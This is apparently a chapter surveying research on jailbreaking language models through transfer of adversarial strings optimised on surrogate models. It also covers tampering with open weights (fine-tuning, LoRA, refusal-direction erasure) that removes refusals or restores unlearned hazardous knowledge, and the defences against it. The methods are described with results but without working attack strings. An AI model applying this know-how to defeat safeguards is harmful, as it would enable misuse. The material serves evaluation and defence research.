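A gradient search needs the weights of some model, but not necessarily those of the model under attack. An attacker could run GCG on an open-weight model and then try the resulting string on a commercial chatbot. Researchers call the model used for the search a surrogate, and they say a string transfers if it also works on a different model.

If strings optimised on one model reliably worked on others, weight access would matter much less for prompt searches. Anyone could use an open model's gradients to find strings for attacking closed models, and an evaluator could measure a closed model's resistance to such attacks without asking for its weights. The first results, in 2023, suggested that strings might transfer this reliably. Later tests mostly found that they fail on unrelated models, especially well-defended ones, but often keep part of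 their effect on close relatives of the model they were optimised on.

### The original claim

The claim comes from the paper that introduced GCG, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Zou and colleagues optimised each string on 25 harmful requests and several models at once, so that it would not depend on the quirks of any one model. They optimised two strings on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They then attached the strings to 388 new requests, which they sent to five commercial models.

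| Target | Request alone | Best string from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one string works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%.)

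The last column is the right one for a worst-case estimate. It is a valid lower bound for anyone with query access, even though the gradients came from other models.

However, the scoring may have inflated the figures. Researchers who ran a later retest criticised the original method, which looked for stock phrases of refusal, as brittle. Zou and colleagues also scored PaLM 2 more leniently than the other models, by drawing eight replies from it for each prompt and counting a success if any complied.

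Even in 2023, transfer varied widely between target models, and the strings had almost no effect on Claude 2. Longer searches sometimes reduced transfer, apparently because the strings fitted the source models too closely. Zou and colleagues also suggest in their abstract that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the 86.6% reflects the similarity between Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and one should not expect the same rate from an arbitrary pair of models.

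### A retest on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used the same groups of source models, optimised three strings for each group and gave each search up to 24 hours. Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, judged the replies. Their measure was the change in the attack success rate (ASR) when they added the string:

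$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with string}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\big).$$

The subtraction matters because some models give harmful answers without an attack. Koala-7B did so for 32% of one set of requests, and a raw success rate would have included those answers even though the string didn't cause them.

The strings transferred to a few models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but mostly failed on the six models that had gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the replies raters prefer. On three of the six (Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-beta), the average change was zero. Since the measure cannot go below zero, none of the strings in those averages can have helped at all. The failure is stronger than it looks because Meade and colleagues tested the strings on the same 25 requests they had optimised them on.

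Optimising strings on preference-trained models didn't help either. Strings from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They draw few conclusions from these two results because OpenAI may have patched the models or put filters around them.

Some of these failures are due to GCG rather than to transfer. When Meade and colleagues optimised strings directly on Llama-2-13B, the attack success rate on that model rose by only 4 points on average. Strings that barely work on the model they were optimised on are weak evidence about whether working strings transfer. Many searches on the preference-trained models found nothing within their 24-hour limit. Meade and colleagues therefore claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable strings, not that none exist.

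### What makes a string carry over

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict transfer. On each of four small open models, they made 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each string on the other 99 requests.

The best predictor involves the model's "refusal direction". To find it, one averages the model's activations over harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless ones:

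$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The more a request's activations point along $v$, the more the model treats it as something to refuse. A string's "push" is the amount by which adding it reduces that component,

$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=\langle a_{\text{request}},v\rangle-\langle a_{\text{request + string}},v\rangle.$$

Taken alone, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 on Llama-2-7B. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning mattered little. When Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's loss, the share of working combinations on Llama-3.2-1B rose by about half, from 1.4% to 2.1%, but nearly all combinations still failed.

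Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues report transfer between models for one pair. Strings optimised on Llama-3.2-1B, the more strongly aligned model, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's strings worked on Llama. So few of Qwen's strings worked on Llama that no predictor of success was significant in the regression.

Results from one pair of models aren't enough to tell which of two explanations accounts for the asymmetry. Strings that overcome a resistant model may be stronger, or Qwen may be easy to break with any string. The second is plausible, because Qwen was also the most vulnerable of the four models when strings optimised on one request were tried on another.

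Comparing several source models on the same target helps to separate the two, and Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) do this in *Beyond Suffixes*. They ran GCG on five open models with 100 requests and tried every model's strings on every other. Some searches put the optimised tokens before the request and others put them after it, but they tested each finished string in both positions. The table gives the best results, counting success in either position.

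| Target | Strings optimised on the target itself | Best strings from another model | Source of those strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 73% | Llama-2-7B |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 59% | Llama-2-7B |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 5% | Llama-2-7B |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 1% | DeepSeek-7B |
| DeepSeek-7B | 15% | 28% | Qwen2.5-7B |

Llama-2 was the hardest model to attack with strings optimised on other models, and strings optimised on it worked best against three of the other four. This supports the idea that strings transfer better when they are optimised on a more resistant model. If that holds generally, people who attack commercial models are at a disadvantage, because the open model they optimise on is usually less resistant than the target.

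The table also shows why a failed transfer is such weak evidence about the target's worst case. An evaluator who had the weights of the other four models but not Llama-2's would have estimated a 1% success rate against Llama-2. The same algorithm reached 41% when it used Llama-2's own weights. For Qwen2.5, the two figures are 5% and 61%.

The result for DeepSeek is the opposite, because strings optimised on Qwen2.5 did nearly twice as well on it as strings optimised on DeepSeek itself. The likely reason, as with TAP's lead over GCG, is a poor gradient search. An evaluator with full access can try strings from other models with almost no extra effort.

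Trying a string in a second position raised success rates more on other models than on the model it was optimised on. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed after the request, and on 73% when also tried before it. The second position added at most 16 percentage points on the model a string was optimised on. A transfer test that tries each string only in its original position can therefore miss most of the successes. No baseline was subtracted from these rates, so some of the successes on Vicuna may be requests it would have answered without the string.

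### From a small open model to commercial ones

None of these target models was near the frontier in 2026. Hofer and colleagues, who compared TAP and GCG on email and banking agents in the study described in the previous section, also tried GCG's strings on larger and better-defended models. They took strings optimised on Qwen3-4B and tested them, unchanged, on seven other models. The test used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with four strings for each combination and six trials per string.

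| Target | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the strings kept much of their effect, even on a model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. Strings optimised for many tasks transferred better, keeping about three quarters of their original success rate on Qwen3-32B, compared with 40% for strings tailored to one task. Optimising for many tasks at once presumably makes a string less dependent on features specific to the source model, which was also the reasoning behind the 2023 design.

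The strings had almost no effect on models outside the family, apart from a modest result on Gemini. The true rates are probably even lower, because Hofer and colleagues chose combinations where the strings had already worked against Qwen3-4B.

TAP, which queried GPT-5 directly, succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, while strings carried over from open models succeeded in under 1% on the same 80 task combinations. Transferring strings was therefore the weaker attack even for someone who could not see GPT-5's weights, and the "under 2%" figure should not be read as a measure of how safe GPT-5 is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what a gradient search on the real weights would have found.

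### Strings, tactics and algorithms

People also say that an attack "transfers" when something other than an exact string carries over, and the evidence differs in each case.

An attack algorithm transfers if it also works when someone runs it on a new target. TAP transferred to GPT-5, though with much less success than on Qwen3-4B. The optimisers in *Claudini* also transferred from practice models to one they had never been run on, but each run used the new target's gradients. Someone who can only send queries could not use such an algorithm, however well it transfers. A high success rate on open models is therefore a reason to rerun the algorithm on a closed model, but it is not an estimate of the success rate there.

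A tactic, such as a false claim of authority or a role-playing story, can be worded in many ways. Because it doesn't depend on particular tokens, it may transfer to another model better than a string does, though not always. Hofer and colleagues found that fake system alerts and override orders often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted the attacker's goal into what the user had already asked for.

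In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested how well a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, collecting ten replies to each.

The answer depended on how similarly the two models represent ordinary text. To measure this, Angell and colleagues fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded which 100 other prompts lay closest to each one in its activations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two resulting sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

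$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|},$$

which is 1 when the models agree on every neighbour and 0 when they agree on none. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, no highly similar pair showed weak prediction, and among models with at least 14 billion parameters the relationship was fairly tight. Some dissimilar pairs also predicted each other well, so low similarity does not guarantee safety.

The result has two drawbacks for an evaluator. It concerns which prompts are likely to transfer, not how many will. Calculating $m$ also requires the activations of both models, so an evaluator who can only query the target cannot use $m$ to choose a surrogate and has to rely on public information about the target's origins.

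### Related models as surrogates

If similarity matters most, a published model related to the target, or a copy trained on the target's outputs, should be a better surrogate than an unrelated model. Experiments on open models have tested both cases, and the results mostly support this prediction.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested relatives. Many companies build a product by downloading an open chat model and fine-tuning it on private data, so an attacker may hold the parent without ever seeing the derivative. Tan and colleagues took eight such parents, fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets (general instructions, coding exercises and maths problems) and attacked the results with 100 harmful requests. Averaged over the eight families, GCG succeeded as follows:

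- 50% with the derivative's own weights
- 22% with only the parent's weights
- 13% with a group of source models chosen without knowing the parent

Knowing the parent therefore helped on average, but it gave less than half of what the derivative's own weights did. In two of the eight families, including the one descended from Llama-2-7B, the uninformed group did better than the parent.

A search designed to find strings that survive fine-tuning did much better. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the parent several times themselves, recorded which strings still worked, and trained simple classifiers to predict survival from the parent's activations. The classifiers were right at least about 75% of the time for Llama-2-7B. The researchers then searched for strings that the classifiers rated as likely to survive.

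These strings succeeded on 76% of requests on average, and the search never queried the target. They did better than GCG run on the target's own weights in all eight families, so the quality of the search again mattered more than whose weights the attacker had. Compared with AutoDAN, the other attack that Tan and colleagues ran directly on the derivatives, they did better in four families and worse in the other four.

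These conditions favour the attacker. The derivatives differed from their parent models only in some extra training on harmless data, which can itself weaken refusals. A developer's closed flagship model is likely to differ more from any model whose weights the company has published, in both size and safety training. The results apply most directly to a small company that has built its service on a downloaded model, because keeping its own version's weights private protects it less than it may think.

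Results were mixed for less closely related models. Strings transferred from smaller to larger Qwen3 models, but not between the two sizes of Llama-2. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised suffixes on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, with some sign that it was higher where the models shared an underlying language model.

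Defenders can also try to stop adapted models from inheriting a base model's vulnerability to these strings. In *Snare* (2026), strings that worked on a base model failed completely on adapted versions of it. But the adapted versions appear to include the paper's own defence, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

An attacker who has no model related to the target can try to make one. *LoFT* (2023) describes fine-tuning a surrogate on the target's replies to prompts close to the harmful ones, and *PAL* (2024) includes a similar optional step. In *PAL*, the attacker uses the surrogate's weights to guide the search and keeps querying the target to check whether the string is improving.

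Angell and colleagues tested a more discreet version. They collected a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a surrogate from another model family to imitate them. To keep the surrogate refusing harmful requests, they mixed in about 5,000 examples of its own refusals. The similarity between the two models rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when they trained Qwen-2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B's replies. In all three pairs they tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target after this training, and so did new GCG strings optimised on the surrogate.

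The GCG comparison used the best checkpoint from each training run, which may exaggerate the gain a little, but the direction was the same at every threshold Angell and colleagues tried. The method is also hard for a provider to notice, because none of the 52,000 requests is harmful and a filter for harmful requests therefore has nothing to flag.

However, a copy can behave like its original without sharing its weaknesses. Meade and colleagues trained a base model on the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused almost as consistently as the original, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks. Yet GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while the original resisted for much longer. Strings that break such a copy may exploit weaknesses the original doesn't have, so an evaluator who builds a surrogate should check whether strings optimised on it work on the target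 before treating it as a stand-in.

Tan, Angell and their colleagues needed their targets' weights for comparison, so they ran all their surrogate tests on open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Whether the advantage holds for a commercial frontier model is partly guesswork. Google describes its open Gemma models as based on the research and technology behind Gemini, which would make Gemma an obvious surrogate for Gemini. Hofer and colleagues tried strings optimised on Qwen against Gemini, so their 7.7% may well understate what a better-chosen surrogate could do.

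### Attacks that a surrogate cannot supply

Even a good surrogate helps only with text attacks. Someone with access to the weights can also add numbers directly to a model's activations, but Gupta and colleagues explain why these attacks usually fail when transferred to another model, even one that behaves identically.

Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and then into an output $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network can give the same output for every input while using a rotated representation, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and a matching readout, $Q^{T}w$. Any altered input fools both networks equally, because they compute the same function. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the output of the first network changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and that of the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. For a random rotation, the second change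 bears no relation to the first. If $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the typical size of its effect on the second, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 numbers in the representation, that is 1.2%, and it is equally likely to push the output in the right or wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, since real models are not random rotations of each other. They optimised soft prompts, sequences of 80 vectors that go straight into the model in place of words, and moved them between models with representations of the same size. The soft prompts mostly did not increase harmful output on the new model. They did transfer between models whose representations were already closely aligned. Such pairs may include a parent model and its fine-tuned derivative.

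A query-only attacker could not use a soft prompt on a closed service in any case, since the service accepts text, not vectors. The limit matters for evaluators who want to know what someone who stole or downloaded the weights could do. Strings optimised on a surrogate can be an imperfect substitute for a prompt search on the target, but an evaluator generally has to alter the target's own activations or weights to find out what such changes do.

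## Fine-tuning and otherwise altering the model

Someone who holds a model's weights can change them, and in tests this has restored far more suppressed ability than prompting has. Che and colleagues used both prompts and alterations to attack models whose ability to answer questions about hazardous biology had been suppressed. Averaged over eight suppression methods, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while the best alteration raised it by 34.

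The 34-point rise applies directly to anyone who downloads or steals a model. Che and colleagues argue that altering a model also helps estimate what people could get from it with prompts not yet discovered. The evidence for this claim is weaker, but if the claim is true, evaluators have a reason to alter even models that the public can only query.

### Ways to alter a model

The most common alteration is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, adjusting the weights in small steps to make the example answers more likely. An attacker can use harmful examples, such as forbidden requests followed by full answers. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a company may accidentally damage a model's safeguards while adapting the model to its business.

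Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to it,

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=16$, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

Other alterations need no training. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. A perturbation attack adds numbers to the activations while the model runs, and the attacker can use gradients to choose those numbers. An attacker can also erase the "refusal direction", described in the previous section, from the weights.

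*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to alter a model besides fine-tuning, including merging two models and storing the weights at lower precision. Researchers have studied these much less than fine-tuning, so an evaluation that includes only fine-tuning may miss an easier attack.

Only one person needs the skill to do any of this, because that person can share the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that ordinary users can download such copies.

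### Why a little training is enough

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Safety training comes later and is much shorter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability itself in place. Further training only has to undo the wrapper, which takes far fewer examples than teaching the ability from scratch.

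O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this explanation well. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on the full collection of documents, then suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's activations on a chosen topic. For other models, they removed documents on the topic before pretraining. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents.

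The circuit-broken and filtered models did about equally well when tested only with questions or prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly brought back the suppressed knowledge in the circuit-broken model but did not change the filtered models. Articles on unrelated topics cannot have taught the circuit-broken model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

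Training on biology papers about the hazardous topics was a harder test. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the suppressed models could withstand.

An evaluator with only query access might therefore have rated the suppressed and filtered models as equally safe to release. That conclusion could be reasonable for a closed model but would be badly wrong for an open-weight one, because someone could restore the suppressed model's knowledge with little effort, whereas they would have to teach it to the filtered model.

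O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no model in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with such passages.

### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues compared prompts and tampering on a larger set of models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which are meant to remove one body of knowledge and keep everything else. They saved eight versions from each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured the knowledge remaining in each version with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on dual-use biology, on which guessing gives a score of 0.25.

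The five prompt attacks included GCG, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. Each prompt had to work for every question, so it could not succeed by pushing the model towards a particular answer. The six tampering attacks were perturbations at two depths in the network, pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

The table gives results for the best version from each method. The last column is the score, from 0 to 1, on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation.

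| Suppression method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
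| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous biology by 44 points. The best prompt attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. With ELM, which trains a model to answer as if it did not know the subject, tampering recovered all of the lost accuracy.

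Tampering also took much less computation. GCG needed between 5,000 and 26,000 runs of the model, while Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps. Their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps, but that is still very little. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. As with the Wikipedia text, such a small amount of harmless material seems unlikely to have taught the model the answers.

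The scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 0.46. A model that scores 0.26 may have lost its test-taking skills along with its knowledge, and fine-tuning may restore both. Seven of the eight methods ended at 0.57 or higher, which this shortcut alone cannot explain. But being able to answer multiple-choice questions is far short of being able to help someone carry out an attack.

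### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for unknown prompts

For a closed model, evaluators worry mainly about a prompt that nobody has found yet. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how much such a prompt could achieve, much as engineers test a structure under more weight than they expect it to carry.

To check the idea, the researchers used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for future ones, since none of the unlearning methods involved training against them. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

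Tampering results also helped predict how well the best prompt attack would do. Che and colleagues fitted a linear regression on models from some unlearning methods and tested it on models from a method left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 with four prompt attacks as predictors, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. This modest gain may understate the benefit, because the prompt attacks were quite similar, and a new kind of attack might be harder to predict from old ones. Tampering results did not consistently help predict the success of an average prompt attack.

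The count of 64 out of 65 is less conclusive than it sounds, because nearly all of the models are successive versions from eight training runs on the same original model. If the 65 models were independent, one failure would make a true failure rate above about 7% unlikely. The evidence is probably closer to eight independent trials than to 65, and eight successes in eight such trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

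The results may not carry over to other tasks either. Tampering success on WMDP-Bio was mostly a poor predictor of results on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks even when it isn't informative about new tasks.

Fine-tuning may also restore knowledge that no prompt can. For representation rerouting, it gave an upper bound of 0.66, while the best prompt reached 0.28. The true worst case for someone typing prompts could be anywhere between the two, so an evaluator who reports 0.66 may overstate it by as much as 38 points. Pruning, perturbations and harmless fine-tuning recovered less, but their results correlated more closely with prompt success across the 65 models. These milder alterations were therefore better guides to which models prompts would break than the attacks that gave the safest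 upper bound.

In a smaller experiment, a prompt attack did exceed the ceiling set by tampering attacks. Che and colleagues tested whether nine versions of Llama-3-8B would answer harmful requests, and included Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Their single-turn tampering attacks generally did no better than Cascade. Anyone with the weights could also run Cascade, so the tampering tests had missed part of the worst case, and they could also miss what an unknown prompt will do.

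A failed tampering attempt could be more useful to an evaluator of a closed model than a successful one. If long and varied fine-tuning cannot bring out an ability, the model probably lacks it, and it is unlikely that a clever prompt would do better. (The same reasoning makes training useful for uncovering a model that hides what it can do.)

### Removing refusals from 21 open models

Tampering has almost always succeeded in removing refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard set of tampering tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

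Earlier studies had often tried a single setting for each attack. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results can be misleading. In one unrestricted run, Qwen3-8B became very compliant, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

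Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and larger models were no more resistant. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data had a smaller effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 under malicious attacks.

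These scores measure how readily a model complies more than how dangerous it is. One model on the list has only 0.6 billion parameters, so it may answer every question and still know little that would help an attacker. Some models were also fairly compliant before they were altered; Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64.

The results weaken the case for using fine-tuning as a stand-in for unknown jailbreaks. If fine-tuning removes the refusals of nearly every model, it produces the same high worst-case estimate of compliance for nearly every model, however well its refusals hold up against prompts. Testing a tampered model mainly shows what would happen if a jailbreak overcame refusals completely, and gives very little evidence of how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

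### Training that is meant to survive tampering

Developers would like to publish weights that people can't easily turn to harmful uses. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is one of the best-known attempts. In each round of training, it simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ for the set of simulated attacks, TAR tries to reduce

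$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big],$$

where $a(\theta)$ are the weights after attack $a$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ grows with the harm the altered model would do. A second term is supposed to preserve general ability. Nothing in the formula protects against attacks outside $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$.

TAR was the only method in the unlearning table that held up, with tampering raising its score by just 8 points. But its conversation score had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12. Che and colleagues combine the two effects in an "unlearning score",

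$$S=\frac{\text{hazardous accuracy lost}-\text{general ability lost}}{\text{hazardous accuracy lost if the model only guessed}}.$$

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with conversation counting for half. TAR reduced hazardous accuracy by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, leaving a model that could barely hold a conversation and was of little use to attackers or anyone else. Pure guessing would reduce hazardous accuracy by 0.45, so TAR's score is $(0.42-0.38)/0.45\approx 0.09$. Representation rerouting reduced general ability by only 0.01 and scored 0.96.

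Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version of TAR that protects refusals. This version lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the protected model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings recommended by the defences' inventors. None of the defences resisted the full set of attacks while preserving general ability.

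An attacker can also keep training the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and found that all were designed for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. They built six of the defences into each of four open models and attacked every protected model at three learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. Each attack made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples.

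In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the unprotected one reached 0.528. In one combination of defence and model, harmfulness stayed below 0.07, but that model had started with much lower general ability than its unprotected counterpart. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences mean little.

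Some attacks do not use fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, erased the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. The share of harmful answers from the SEAM model rose from at most 2% to between 73% and 96% on three sets of requests.

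Those figures count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model complied, which also gives the judge 96 chances to make a mistake. With one edited version, chosen in advance using separate requests, the SEAM model answered 58%, 84% and 8% of the three sets of requests. The TAR model answered 6%, 30% and 40%, compared with 5%, 4% and 29% before any edit. With all 96 versions, TAR reached 26% on the first set, but Kuo and colleagues' tables give conflicting figures for the other two, 62% or 68% for the second and 33% or 77% for the third. Even the one-version results show that a model can pass a fine-tuning test and still fail against a simple edit.

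One newer defence has made some progress. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, a June 2026 paper from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, introduces PATCHER, which trains against much longer simulated attacks than TAR and saves computation by reusing each attack several times. The researchers applied it to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then ran full fine-tuning with three harmful datasets and tested the results on three sets of requests.

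Compared with ordinary safety training, PATCHER lowered the attack success rate in all nine combinations. The largest reduction was from 56% to 18%, and the smallest was from 76% to 71%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every combination, with attack success rates between 72% and 97%. PATCHER would still need to withstand longer attacks and simple edits before anyone could rely on it.

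Defences have generally done much worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred. Counting steps can make a defence sound harder to break than it is, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Even the 10,000-step attack on the filtered biology models took O'Brien and colleagues only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding suitable training data.

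The worst case for someone with the weights therefore remains uncertain. Simulated tampering gives only a lower bound on it. Tse and colleagues describe such tampering as a way to get tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour, which may be roughly right for people who can only send prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorous estimation of worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Few developers attempt it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests beforehand.

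### What a fine-tuning service gives an attacker

A customer who alters a closed model through a fine-tuning service chooses the training examples and some settings, but can't prune the model, perturb its activations or edit out its refusal direction. The developer can inspect the examples, test the altered model before releasing it to the customer, filter its answers and delete it later.

Early fine-tuning services offered little protection against misuse. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes another in which researchers used OpenAI's service to remove GPT-4's refusal training. At about the same time, removing the safety training from the largest open Llama 2 chat model cost under $200.

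Providers have since added checks. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (October 2025) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service as rejecting a whole training job if its filter flags a single example. The filter also caught the researchers' first attempts to disguise harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes a log from the same service in which OpenAI tests a newly trained model against its usage policies before the customer can use it. Price is a minor obstacle, since training GPT-4o mini on two ordinary instruction datasets cost $17 and $38.

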